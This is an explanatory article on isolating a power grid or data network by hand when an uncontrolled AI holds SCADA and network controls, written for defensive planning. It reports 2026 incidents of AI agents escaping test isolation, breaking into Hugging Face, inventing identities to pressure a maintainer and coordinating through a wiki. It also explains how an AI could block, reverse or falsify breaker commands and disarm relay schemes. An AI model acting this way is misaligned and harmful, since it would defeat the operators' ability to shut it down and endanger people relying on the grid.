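# Isolating a power grid or network by hand when an AI holds its digital controls

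## How electricity and data networks are switched

Manual isolation means disconnecting part of a power grid or data network by working at the equipment itself instead of sending commands from a control room. Electricity companies do it routinely, mostly so that crews can repair lines safely. It could also be used against an uncontrolled AI, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' instructions and that they cannot stop by ordinary means. If such a system took over the control rooms' computers, cutting off a region or an industry by hand could deny it electricity or contact with other machines, but workers could not rely on their usual tools.

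Isolation can mean cutting a sector's power ties, cutting its data links, or both. The two jobs involve different equipment and usually different staff, and finishing one does not finish the other. They overlap in one place, the operational technology (OT) that power companies use to run their grids. OT is the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to office systems. Its main component is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which lets a control room monitor and operate equipment many miles away.

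### Substations, breakers and disconnectors

A substation is a place where power lines meet. Its transformers raise or lower the voltage, and its switches connect each line to a busbar, the common conductor through which power passes from one line to another. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a Polish national cybersecurity team's account of attacks on energy sites in December 2025, describes a typical small substation, where a transformer raises the output of a wind or solar farm to 110 kilovolts and the distribution company monitors and controls the connection remotely. Such sites typically have no staff, so anyone who wants to work a switch by hand has to drive there first.

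SnoPUD's *Appendix II* (2020), the switching glossary of a public electricity company in Washington State, defines a circuit breaker as a device that can interrupt a circuit under overload or fault (a short circuit). It can also interrupt ordinary load. Its contacts sit inside a sealed chamber of oil, insulating gas or vacuum. When they separate under load, current keeps flowing through the gap as an arc, a channel of very hot, conducting gas. The chamber cools the arc and extinguishes it at one of the instants when the alternating current passes through zero.

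A disconnector (American utilities say disconnect switch) has no such chamber. It is usually a metal blade that swings away from its contact in open air, leaving a large, secure gap that is often easy to see. If it is opened under load, the arc just stretches. *Oil Switch*, a page from a training manual for line workers, explains that the arc can then jump to another conductor or to grounded metal, cause a short circuit, and melt part of the switch. The person holding the handle may be standing underneath. Operators therefore normally open the breaker first to stop the current, then the disconnectors on either side of it to make the gap secure.

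"Cannot interrupt load" is a simplification, though. SnoPUD's *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)* sorts the company's high-voltage switches by what each can safely break:

- The plainest disconnect can drop the small current that one unloaded transformer draws, or the charging current of up to 2 miles of line (the current a line takes merely from being live).
- A faster type manages the charging current of 20 miles of line.
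- A third type can break a loop, where the current has another way round, but cannot drop load.
- A load interrupter can drop a loaded line up to its rating, and a circuit breaker any load up to its rating.

These distinctions determine whether a crew can open a given switch. *UFC 3-560-01*, a US military electrical safety manual, requires workers to assume that a disconnect cannot break load unless they have positive proof that it can.

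Breakers also open automatically. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and trips the breaker when the readings match a fault. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, defines a protection system in *Project 2007-17 Definition of Protection System* (2012) as including the relay, the sensors, any communications the system needs, the station's direct-current supply, and the wiring up to and including the breaker's trip coil. *The Power of Modern Relays Enables Fundamental Changes in Protection and Control*, a paper by Thompson from a relay manufacturer, points out that a power system can run without automation or remote control but not without protection. Operators therefore can't deal with a compromised relay by switching it off and leaving the line live.

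### One opening command, from screen to breaker

Suppose an operator wants to open a line. In a fairly conventional installation the command travels like this:

1. The operator picks the breaker on a diagram of the substation and clicks to open it.
2. The SCADA server passes the command to its communications front end, the part that handles the various protocols, polls the distant devices in turn and queues messages, in the description of KTH's *SCADA Systems*, a lecture from the Swedish technical university.
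3. The message crosses a communications link, which may be optical fibre, radio, a leased telephone circuit or a cellular connection.
4. At the substation it reaches the remote terminal unit (RTU), a microprocessor device that turns messages into electrical signals for the equipment, and turns the equipment's condition into messages for the control room.
5. The RTU acts on the breaker's control circuit, either directly or through a bay controller or protective relay, the devices that look after one line's set of switches.
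6. A contact closes, and current from the station battery flows through the trip coil, a small electromagnet on the breaker.
7. The coil releases a latch, and a spring (in some designs compressed gas or oil) throws the contacts apart within a fraction of a second.

A signal reporting the new position then travels back up the same path, and the symbol on the operator's screen changes. *Supervisory Control*, a trade-press explanation of the sequence, adds two parts around the fifth step. The interposing relay is a small relay between the RTU's output card and the high-voltage device. Interlocking is wiring that blocks an operation in the wrong order, such as opening a disconnector while its breaker is still closed.

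The first five steps depend largely on computers and software, while the last two use a battery, a coil, a latch and a spring. The battery is needed because a breaker has to open even when the grid around it is faulty or dead. Thompson calls the battery system probably the most critical system in the substation.

*Substation Circuit Breaker SCADA Cut-Over* (Stokes, 2018), an Idaho National Laboratory project report, describes a control path with more links than the list. It follows a single gas-filled breaker as its substation moved from an old SCADA system to a new one. Commands ran from the dispatcher's console over fibre to a network hub in the substation, then by Ethernet cable to the RTU, then through a terminal panel to the breaker. If the gas pressure in the breaker fell, the RTU raised an alarm; if the pressure kept falling, the RTU used other devices to isolate the breaker from the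 grid and then locked it out, because a breaker short of gas cannot be relied on to break a circuit. Once the new wiring was in place, the dispatcher opened and closed the breaker from the console, and a lineman did the same by hand at the substation.

Engineers call that second way of working the breaker local control. Thompson defines local manual control as any command that originates inside the substation, whether from a handle on a panel or a click on a computer in the substation's control building. In the traditional arrangement, the handle was fairly independent of SCADA, which acted through its own interposing relays in the RTU cabinet. Integrated designs remove those relays, and often the RTU as well, so the remote command arrives as a message to a protective relay. The on-site computer also sends its commands to a protective relay, in some designs the same one, so a person using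 that computer still relies on software to open the breaker.

The arrangement a crew will find depends on the station's age. EEPower's *Substation Components Part 7* notes that a refitted station may keep an RTU as the collection point for SCADA, while a new digital station connects its relays, screens and engineering computer to a shared network with a gateway to the control centre. According to IEEE's *Substation automation*, the same device increasingly handles both protection and automation. Much equipment also has a local/remote selector, which SnoPUD defines as a switch at the device that enables or disables supervisory control. This selector may be a physical switch or a software setting, which matters when the software isn't trusted.

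The path that carries commands to a breaker is separate from the path that carries power. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged remote terminal units (RTUs) there. CERT Polska reports that the distribution companies lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. A breaker that receives no command stays as it is. An uncontrolled AI with a working command path would be a more serious problem than the lost communication in Poland, because it could send its own commands or show the control room a breaker as open when it was closed.

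### How a data network carries traffic, and what controls it

Data networks have a similar split between the equipment that carries data and the equipment that controls its flow, but the split is harder to see because both are computers.

Data travels in packets, each labelled with a destination address. A router has several ports, each leading to a different cable or radio link, and sends each packet out of the right one. To choose the port, the router finds the best match for the packet's address in its forwarding table, which lists address ranges and the port for each. This process, called forwarding, happens millions of times a second without a person or central computer handling any individual packet.

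Controlling the network means deciding what goes into the tables. In a traditional network, each router runs software that exchanges messages with neighbouring routers about which addresses they can reach, then works out its own table. If somebody cuts a cable, the routers on either side detect the break, updates pass from router to router, and within seconds or minutes the traffic takes another route if there is one. Engineers can also log in to a router and change its settings directly.

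In a software-defined network (SDN), central software called the controller chooses the routes that traffic takes. It keeps a map of the whole network and sends each device a list of forwarding rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, such as sending packets from one address to another through port 3, or dropping packets of a certain kind. The controller often also sets the policy on who may communicate with whom. Anyone who controls it can therefore open or close paths across the whole network from one place. Most traffic usually passes directly between devices without going through the controller. Switching off the controller need not stop this traffic, because devices can often keep using the last rules they received.

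In the case of Stokes's breaker, a wrong setting cut off the new RTU from the dispatcher's console as effectively as unplugging it would have. When the RTU came on, test messages reached the hub in the substation, so the fibre was sound, but one port on the hub was misconfigured. Commands got through once the team changed the port's configuration.

Network engineers also build deliberate barriers. Logical separation means that two networks share cables and devices, and only software settings keep them apart. Physical separation means that they share no active equipment. Logical separation is cheap and works well against outsiders, but it gives very little protection against an opponent with administrator rights on the shared device, because those rights are enough to remove the barrier.

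### Sectionalizing and islanding: a region with three tie lines

SnoPUD defines sectionalizing as dividing lines, cables or a substation busbar into sections. Its usual purpose is to contain faults. When a tree falls on a line, a device upstream opens, and everyone beyond it loses power so that everyone else can keep it. The Rural Utilities Service's *Design Guide for Sectionalizing Distribution Lines* (2012), a US government handbook for rural electricity cooperatives, says that every such device sets a priority of service, because it cuts off the customers downstream in favour of the rest. Some sectionalizing is automatic. SnoPUD has high-voltage switches that open or close by themselves when voltage disappears or returns, which is useful in a storm but a problem for anyone who wants a switch to stay open.

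An electrical island is a part of the grid that runs with no live connection to the rest. Sectionalizing can create one, but a section without its own generation loses power.

Northvale, an invented region, uses 500 megawatts (MW) and generates 380. Three tie lines join it to the surrounding grid. The North line brings in 90 MW, the East line brings in 60, and the South line carries 30 out to a neighbour. The net import of 120 MW makes up the shortfall.

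Opening the North line leaves Northvale no more isolated than before, because it still draws the 120 MW it needs over the other two lines. The East line might rise to 100 MW while the South line reverses and brings in 20 MW. If the East line is opened as well, the South line has to carry all 120 MW. If that is more than it can carry, its protective relay may trip it, making Northvale an island at an unplanned time.

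If the third line opens, whether by choice or not, Northvale has 380 MW of generation against 500 MW of demand, a shortfall of 24%. The generators slow down under the excess load, and the frequency of the supply (50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country) falls with them. Even if the local power stations can quickly add 50 MW, customers using about 70 MW still have to be disconnected, and underfrequency relays will start doing this automatically if no one does it sooner. An operator who has time therefore adjusts generation and load first, until the ties carry almost no power, and then opens the last one. Afterwards, someone has to keep the island's generation and demand balanced minute by minute. Before a breaker closes to reconnect the island to the grid, the voltages and frequencies on the two sides must match.

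None of this disconnects Northvale's data links. High-voltage lines often have optical fibre inside the earth wire that runs along the top of the towers, and opening the breakers at each end of a line does not affect the light in the fibre. Northvale could be a complete electrical island while its control computers, and whatever else was running there, stayed in full contact with the outside world. Its data links could also be cut while its power lines stayed connected.

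Some grid operators have considered running as islands on purpose. Staff of FERC, the US federal energy regulator, worked with NERC and its regional bodies to ask eight power companies how they would restart the grid after a blackout if SCADA were unavailable. The companies said that if a cyber event had knocked out SCADA, and it was unclear whether anyone had fixed the underlying problem, it might be more reliable to stay in separate islands until the risk had eased. They also said they would send field staff to do the switching that SCADA normally does, and that everything would take longer. These answers are encouraging, but the eight companies were volunteers describing their own plans. Those plans were also for restarting a grid after a blackout, which is a different task from cutting a region out of a live grid when an opponent may be able to close the breakers again.

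To isolate Northvale completely, people would therefore have to open three tie lines and cut every data link that crosses the boundary. Operators could normally do most of this with a few clicks, which would send commands through SCADA servers, RTUs, digital relays and network controllers. An uncontrolled AI might hold those same channels, in which case people would need another way to open the switches.

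## Deciding which connections to cut

Responders have to choose what to disconnect before crews go out to substations. They can cut the data links into the sector, the power ties to neighbouring grids, or the electricity supply to the computers that run the AI. Each cut stops something different, and a bad choice could leave the AI in control while taking away tools that responders need.

### What each cut stops

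Cutting the data links across the sector's boundary stops an AI outside from sending commands in. It also stops software inside from receiving instructions, fetching new code or sending out what it has found. The power keeps flowing, as it did in the Polish attack of December 2025. But software already inside keeps running and can still use any controls its computers can reach.

Finding all the links is also hard. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, Hammer's commentary on US utilities, describes some of them. Operators check a plant from home over a remote login, and vendors log in from other states. A transformer samples its own oil and sends the results to the manufacturer's website. Household meters report to a utility computer that can send commands back. A crew that cuts the main fibre but misses the vendor's login leaves a way in.

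Opening the power ties turns the region into an electrical island, which limits the spread of outages. If an AI shut down power stations in Northvale, the neighbouring grids would not have to make up the loss, and disturbances in those grids would not reach Northvale. But the data paths stay open, and islanding can make any controls the AI still holds in the region more dangerous, because the island is easier to destabilise than the larger grid. Suppose the AI can still trip a 100 MW generator. In a large grid with 50,000 MW running, that is 0.2% of generation, and the other generators can cover it. In an islanded Northvale, it is 26% of the 380 MW available, and automatic relays would probably start disconnecting customers.

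Cutting the computers' electricity supply is the only one of the three cuts that stops the software itself. It works if the machines have no other source of power and the AI has no copy elsewhere, and both conditions can easily fail. Data centres and control centres have batteries and diesel generators to keep running through a blackout. Opening the line outside may have no effect for hours or days unless someone enters the building, stops the generators and disconnects the batteries.

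Copies are a worse problem. Large AI models already run across several data centres, and some are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers that make up the model). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns that people can copy open-weight models, pass them on and run them on private systems where they can't be monitored. No one could list all the buildings where such a model might be running. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability.

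### Three places the AI could be

Suppose the AI runs on computers in another country and sends commands into Northvale's control rooms through stolen logins. Northvale's crews can't reach the AI's power supply, but cutting the data links is enough if they find every one. They can leave the tie lines closed and keep importing 120 MW, unless the AI has also taken over a neighbouring grid and is causing disturbances there. The main risk is that the AI expected to lose contact and left behind software set to act later.

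The AI may be inside the control centre of one Northvale utility, either because it broke in or because the utility installed it. An article on Energy Central, a power industry site, raises the question of whether anyone could be certain that an AI agent with authority to de-energize a line in an emergency would never create a false emergency. Cutting Northvale's outside links keeps this AI from spreading to other utilities, but leaves it in command of the substations it already controls. It is more urgent to cut the data links between the control centre and its substations. The breakers then stay as they are until people on site operate them.

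After that, a supply cut makes sense, because the computers are in a known building, or in two if the utility keeps a backup control centre. If staff switch off the main control centre first, the backup may take over with the AI's software already on it. Staff would also lose their view of the grid before anyone had reached the substations. Opening the tie lines would protect the neighbours, but Northvale would then have to balance its own supply and demand by hand, while the AI might still be able to trip its generators.

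In the third case there are copies of the AI on both sides of the boundary, and no single cut is enough. If crews clean up one control centre while its outside links still work, the AI may be back the next day. They have to close the boundary first and then work through the sites inside it one by one. A supply cut removes only the copies that people know about, and copies outside the boundary would survive whatever Northvale did. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a global internet shutdown for a threat of that kind, but a region that mainly wants to keep its own power on does not need to go that far.

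A data cut helps in all three cases, though in the second it has to be made in a different place. It doesn't directly black anyone out, so it is the easiest of the three to order when information is incomplete.

### How plausible is such control?

All of this assumes that an AI could take over a grid's controls. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks where experts plant weaknesses along a chain of steps and measure how far an attacker gets. AISI has used two to test recent models. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which takes seven steps according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

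In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, was the first to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but could not finish Cooling Tower. That failure gives power companies only limited reassurance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary IT sections, so the result did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part of the range.

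The range remained unsolved for only about another month. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same Anthropic model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. It was the first model to complete both.

These tests favored the attacker. The networks were small, and the model started with access to them. Nobody was watching for intruders, there was no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AI agents seem to take over undefended networks easily. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an agent took over both simulated exercise networks when nobody opposed it, though one of them had default passwords on its network equipment. A real control room has staff who might notice breakers opening for no reason. AISI says its evidence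 does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

AI models may be better at planning an attack than at carrying one out. Frenos, a security company, gave 10 unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also classed as frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32%. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos stressed that its tests did not show a model choosing a target or executing an attack without human direction. The same article mentions a January attack on a Mexican water utility,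 in which people used Anthropic's Claude to find the monitoring interfaces but failed to get into the operational controls.

### Agents in outside systems in 2026

There doesn't seem to be a public case of an AI system holding a power grid's controls. Hammer says that no cyberattack of any kind has blacked out the US grid. But in several cases in 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems without authorization.

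The most serious incident was in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's account, which AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* summarizes, the agents communicated through an internal software service and exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. They then used exposed passwords to break into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Outside investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July.

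Later that month AISI had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same test, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

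AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and it is not sure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. OpenAI likewise says that incidents involving its models in outside evaluations happened under conditions that did not reflect ordinary use.

Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that in September researchers announced finding 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had turned an obscure German wiki into a message board. Shortly before the story broke, human saboteurs had attacked power infrastructure in Germany using physical methods.

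None of these incidents involved a substation, but the channels the agents used are relevant to isolating one. The agents used an internal software service, a code-sharing site and a wiki. Blocking only the routes people already distrust would probably have left all three open, which is an argument for unplugging every link across a boundary. Detection can also be slow. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing it, but OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face break-in until six days after it ended, so a utility that waits for firm proof before cutting any connection could lose a week.

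### Is the equipment too varied to command?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that an AI could control a grid at scale even after breaking into parts of it. In an older report on grid cyberattacks, the US think tank CFR counted 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations. Their equipment comes from many manufacturers and several decades, and the drawings are often out of date. A command that opens a breaker at one substation may do nothing at the next.

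The record of human attackers supports the sceptics. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* (2024) examined what it would take to cause more than $100 billion in damage, and argued that even states struggle to carry out much smaller attacks. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would require blacking out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is around ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. GovAI finds no single technical bottleneck that would prevent such an attack, and thinks the main constraint is operational capacity. That constraint is less reassuring when the attacker is an AI, because an AI that can run many copies of itself may have more capacity than any team of people.

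Laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton weaken the argument about poor documentation. The company built a mock factory in Virginia with equipment from different manufacturers, including programmable controllers, operators' screens, a SCADA platform, a motor and a robotic arm. It gave AI models the boundaries of the network and some general direction, but no source code or technical documents. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade-press report, says the models met their goals in all eight scenarios. In one, they were acting inside the industrial control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the perimeter. In another, they altered the wrong version of an operator's display, examined the live connections to find the version the control room was using, and then changed that one.

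A more direct reply to the sceptics is that the SCADA gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller that the models had identified. Whoever set up the plant had already solved the problem of varied equipment by connecting it all to one system. An AI in a utility's control centre would be in much the same position, since SCADA is designed to let one operator command many kinds of device without knowing the details of each.

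The lab results are limited evidence because a person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect, and a mock factory is much smaller than a grid. Firewalls and network separation slowed or blocked some of the attempts. In one test, a local-control setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely, which is encouraging for plans to take over equipment by hand.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that nine frontier models all scored zero when Booz Allen tested them on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of production software. But attackers often don't need a new flaw. In Hammer's reading of the official record, every confirmed incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility came through something like a shared password, a factory default or a remote login that someone had left on.

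Variety probably protects a continent much better than it protects a region. An attacker would have to get into many separate systems to take over all 3,300 utilities, but one or two control centres might be enough to take over Northvale's.

### Choosing before anyone knows who the attacker is

The three cases above assume that people know where the AI is. In a real emergency, they might not even know that they are dealing with an AI. RAND, a US research organisation, explored this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times beginning in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In each run, 11 to 14 people played members of the US National Security Council in a two-hour meeting. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

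The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players had to advise the president while nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

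In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its help, so many players wanted a faster way to identify the attacker.

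They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and hardening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. This fits the three Northvale cases, where a data cut was useful wherever the AI was. A data cut would also be useful against human hackers. Opening a region's power ties is much harder to justify without knowing the attacker, because customers may lose power immediately and the benefit depends on where the trouble comes from.

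An exercise like this can show what experienced people would ask for, but not whether their choices would work. In all four runs, the players questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown at all. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug and, without one, used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list is far too coarse, since a crew needs the name of a particular breaker or cable. Smith and colleagues also report a worry that shutdown switches might not work if the AI had already compromised the equipment they were supposed to stop. Some players suggested building the switches physically into the machines.

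## Tracing which isolation actions depend on digital control

The players' worry about shutdown switches is really about wiring. A switch works against an AI only if no device that the AI controls sits between the person's hand and the contacts that have to open. Some of the actions that would isolate Northvale meet this condition, but many don't. A few appear to meet it, but the wiring diagrams show that they don't.

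An AI could defeat an isolation action in three ways. It could block the command. It could reverse the result, for example by closing a breaker that a crew has just opened. It could falsify the report, so that the control room's display shows a closed breaker as open. Crews have to deal with each of these separately, because the AI may be able to reverse an action that it couldn't block.

### Commands from a distance

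Opening a breaker from the control room is exposed to all three, because the command and the report of the breaker's position both travel through SCADA. An AI that controlled the SCADA server could discard the command, or let it through and close the breaker again a minute later while the operator's screen still showed it as open.

Companies protect this path mostly against breakdowns and mistakes. ElectraNet's *Substation Automation System* (2024), the design requirements of South Australia's transmission company, calls for two gateways (the modern form of an RTU) in each substation. It also requires operators to select a breaker before they can operate it, so that a stray click doesn't open a line. An AI controlling the operator's console could complete both steps, and either gateway would pass the command on.

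Feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to its customers, have their own switches. Many are reclosers, which are breakers with built-in relays and sensors. A recloser opens by itself when a branch falls on the line, then closes again to test whether the fault has cleared. Companies increasingly connect these switches to software that locates a fault, disconnects the damaged section and restores power to everyone else.

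*Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025) describes running such software from a controller in the substation. It also describes a central controller that closes breakers after a trip, so operators don't have to close them one at a time. Both features are useful after a storm, but during an isolation, restoration software could reconnect a section that a crew had just cut off, even if the AI had never touched the software. Someone therefore has to disable it first, preferably at the switch.

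### The screen and the panel on site

A crew that drives to a substation may find both a computer screen and a panel switch for opening a breaker from inside the control building. The two work very differently in a substation built to ElectraNet's requirements, where commands from the screen go through the same gateway as commands from the distant control room. The gateway checks them against its interlocking program, then passes them to the unit that controls that line's equipment. If the AI controls the gateway, the crew gains nothing by using the screen.

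The panel is more promising, because ElectraNet requires every breaker to have a hard-wired trip and close control and position indicator that are independent of the relays and the rest of the automation. The company wants this in case the line's control unit fails, but it would work just as well if the unit were under hostile control. The switch needs only the station battery and the trip coil, so the AI can't block it. However, the AI may still be able to close the breaker through the remote path until the crew disables that path, and it can also show the control room a false position. These requirements are for new designs, and older substations may have better or worse arrangements.

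If a breaker has a mechanical trip, a person in the yard can release its latch directly, without the battery. But ElectraNet doesn't normally allow controls beside live equipment, and it reserves any that exist for maintenance, when the equipment is already isolated. A company's rules may therefore forbid the method that depends least on software, and for good reason, since a person standing next to a breaker is in danger if it fails.

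Software can also interfere with the next step, opening the disconnectors. EirGrid's *Protection, Control and Metering* (2022), the Irish grid operator's specification for offshore wind connections, puts interlocking in each line's control unit and applies it to every switching command, local or remote. If the AI made an open breaker appear closed, the interlocking might block a motor-driven disconnector from moving, even with the crew beside it. EirGrid prefers hard-wired interlocks between lines where practical, and asks designers to consider a key-operated override.

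### Digital substations, where messages replace copper

In a conventional substation, copper wires carry the trip current from the control building to each breaker in the yard. Other wires bring measurements of current and voltage back to the relays.

IEC 61850, an international standard for communication between substation devices, lets designers replace most of this copper with a network. Hartmann, in *The Copper Diet*, a paper from the equipment maker GE, explains the arrangement:

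1. Electronic boxes called merging units stand in the yard near the breakers. They turn the measurements into numbers and send them to the relays over optical fibre.
2. A relay that detects a fault sends a message back over the fibre.
3. The merging unit receives the message and closes a contact, which sends current to the trip coil.

The only copper wiring left runs from the box to the breaker, a distance of 20 to 50 feet in a typical open-air substation. For each breaker, this wiring includes one circuit for tripping, one for closing and four for reporting the breaker's condition.

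A trip command that used to be a current in a wire is now a message that several devices have to handle correctly. *Protection and Control System Impacts from The Digital World*, a paper from Hitachi Energy, acknowledges that the communication system becomes critical to clearing a fault. Some large utilities have worked on this change. In *Case Studies of IEC 61850 Process Bus Systems*, Bettler, Silva and colleagues (2020), three of whom work for US power companies, discuss how to replace parts of hard-wired trip circuits with digital messages.

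The breaker still has a latch and a spring, so a person can trip it at the mechanism as before. A fully digital design can lose the switch in the control building, because there may be no wire connecting it to the breaker. Designers can keep this wiring. Hartmann shows manual trip and close switches wired from the control building to the yard alongside the network, and suggests this for refitted substations where the wires already exist. EirGrid requires two independent trip circuits for each breaker. It also requires emergency push-buttons that trip the breaker whatever the position of the local/remote selector, although a crew would still want to know whether the button is wired directly to the trip coil.

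Designers also duplicate equipment, which helps less against an AI than against a breakdown. Hartmann's high-voltage design has two sets of merging units, networks and relays, and he describes an option in which two computers run the protection for a whole substation. Two identical computers probably share the same weaknesses. EirGrid requires designers to buy the two main relays from different manufacturers when they do equivalent jobs, so one flaw is less likely to disable both. But either relay can trip the breaker, so an AI could disconnect a line by controlling only one of them.

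### Selectors and locks that are partly software

The local/remote selector can also depend on digital control. On older switchgear it is typically a rotary switch that physically breaks the remote control circuit, so a remote command has no path to the coil. EirGrid also accepts a button on a relay or a programmed button on a screen. Schneider Electric, a manufacturer, describes switchgear with both a physical selector on each breaker's front panel and an on-screen toggle. Only a logged-in user with the right permissions can change the toggle, but an AI with a stolen login might have those permissions.

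A physical key may only send a signal to software. In Corna and Oliveira's scheme, a worker turns a key at the equipment, a digital input on the relay registers it, and the relay's logic then rejects every command from the network. The scheme doesn't prevent anyone from operating the breaker by hand. The key works well against a compromised control room, but it might not work if the AI had altered the relay's software, because the relay could then keep accepting network commands after the key is turned. Other settings in the scheme are weaker still, because a network message can give control to the substation's screen or allow several places to send commands at once.

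Corna and Oliveira tested a relay set to accept commands only from its own level, the equipment for one line. It blocked commands from the substation's screen, from SCADA and from the automatic controllers working alongside them. It accepted a command entered by a person on its display, but also one from an automatic controller for the same line. Putting a breaker under local control can therefore leave an automatic controller able to operate it.

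Lockouts have a similar weakness. After a serious fault, a traditional lockout relay trips the breaker and keeps it from closing until a person resets a handle. In Hartmann's design, contacts inside the merging unit block closing instead. If the unit loses power or communications, the contacts open and the breaker stays in its last position. Once the unit recovers, it allows or blocks closing as the relays command. A crew relying on this lockout to keep a tie line open would be trusting the relays' software. Hartmann says that some operators may insist on keeping the traditional device, but in his example a protective relay reads that device's position, so it isn't fully independent either.

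### Relays that act without the control room

Some relays could isolate part of the grid without a command. The most common example is underfrequency relays, which disconnect customers when generation falls short. Each one measures the frequency at its own substation and trips selected feeders if the frequency drops below a set value. It needs no link to the control room, and it acts much faster than a crew could.

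Suppose Northvale's last tie line opens before anyone has prepared, leaving 380 MW of generation for 500 MW of demand. Its underfrequency relays are set to disconnect 40 MW of demand at each of three steps. As the frequency falls, all three steps operate, cutting demand by 120 MW and balancing the island. If the AI had disabled one step, Northvale would still be 40 MW short. The frequency might keep falling until the generators' own protection disconnected them, blacking out the whole region.

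Separation schemes can isolate a region, which load shedding can't do by itself because it doesn't open tie lines. These schemes are sets of relays that detect signs of a spreading disturbance, such as a sudden swing in the power crossing a boundary, and open the ties to save one side. Some also need messages between substations. A scheme on Northvale's three tie lines could turn it into an island within seconds, but only after the electrical trouble had started, so an AI that kept the voltage and frequency normal while it spread through the control computers would never trigger the scheme.

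Both kinds of relay can also be changed remotely. ElectraNet wants its control centres to be able to arm and disarm automatic schemes, send them new set points, and switch a relay between setting groups, which are stored sets of values that engineers prepare in advance for different grid conditions. Its engineers can also reconfigure devices remotely. This is convenient for a company with substations spread over a huge area, but an AI with the same access could disarm a separation scheme before anyone needed it, or make relays disconnect customers when nothing was wrong.

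Crews can cut off this access by disconnecting the relays from the outside network, but in a digital substation they have to pick the right cable. Hartmann's design has two networks. The station bus connects the relays to the screens, the gateways and SCADA, while the process bus connects them to the equipment in the yard. A relay without the station bus may lose some signals from other relays, but it can still measure its line and trip the breaker. Without the process bus it can do neither, and a fault on the line could continue until more distant equipment cleared it. Disconnecting the relays doesn't undo changes the AI has already made to their settings, so someone would have to compare the settings with a copy that the AI couldn't have edited.

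### Shutting down a direct-current link

Some regions exchange power over direct-current links, which can join grids that don't run in step with each other. A converter station at each end changes alternating current to direct current or back, using electronic switches that on-site computers must time precisely. Operators normally shut a link down by reducing its power to zero, stopping the converters and then opening the alternating-current breakers that connect each station to its grid.

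The gradual part depends on the control computers. An AI that held them could refuse to reduce the power, restart the link or reverse the flow. A crew also can't simply open a switch in the direct-current line, because an ordinary breaker can put out its arc only when the current passes through zero, and direct current never does. Special direct-current breakers exist, but many links don't have them.

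The crew can still open the alternating-current breakers at a converter station, by hand if necessary, but this stops the exchange of power abruptly. If Northvale's East line were a direct-current link bringing in 60 MW, the region would lose all 60 at once, and the other two lines would have to make up the difference immediately. Some converter equipment can also stay charged after the breakers open, so opening them doesn't make it safe to touch.

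### Changing network rules and unplugging cables

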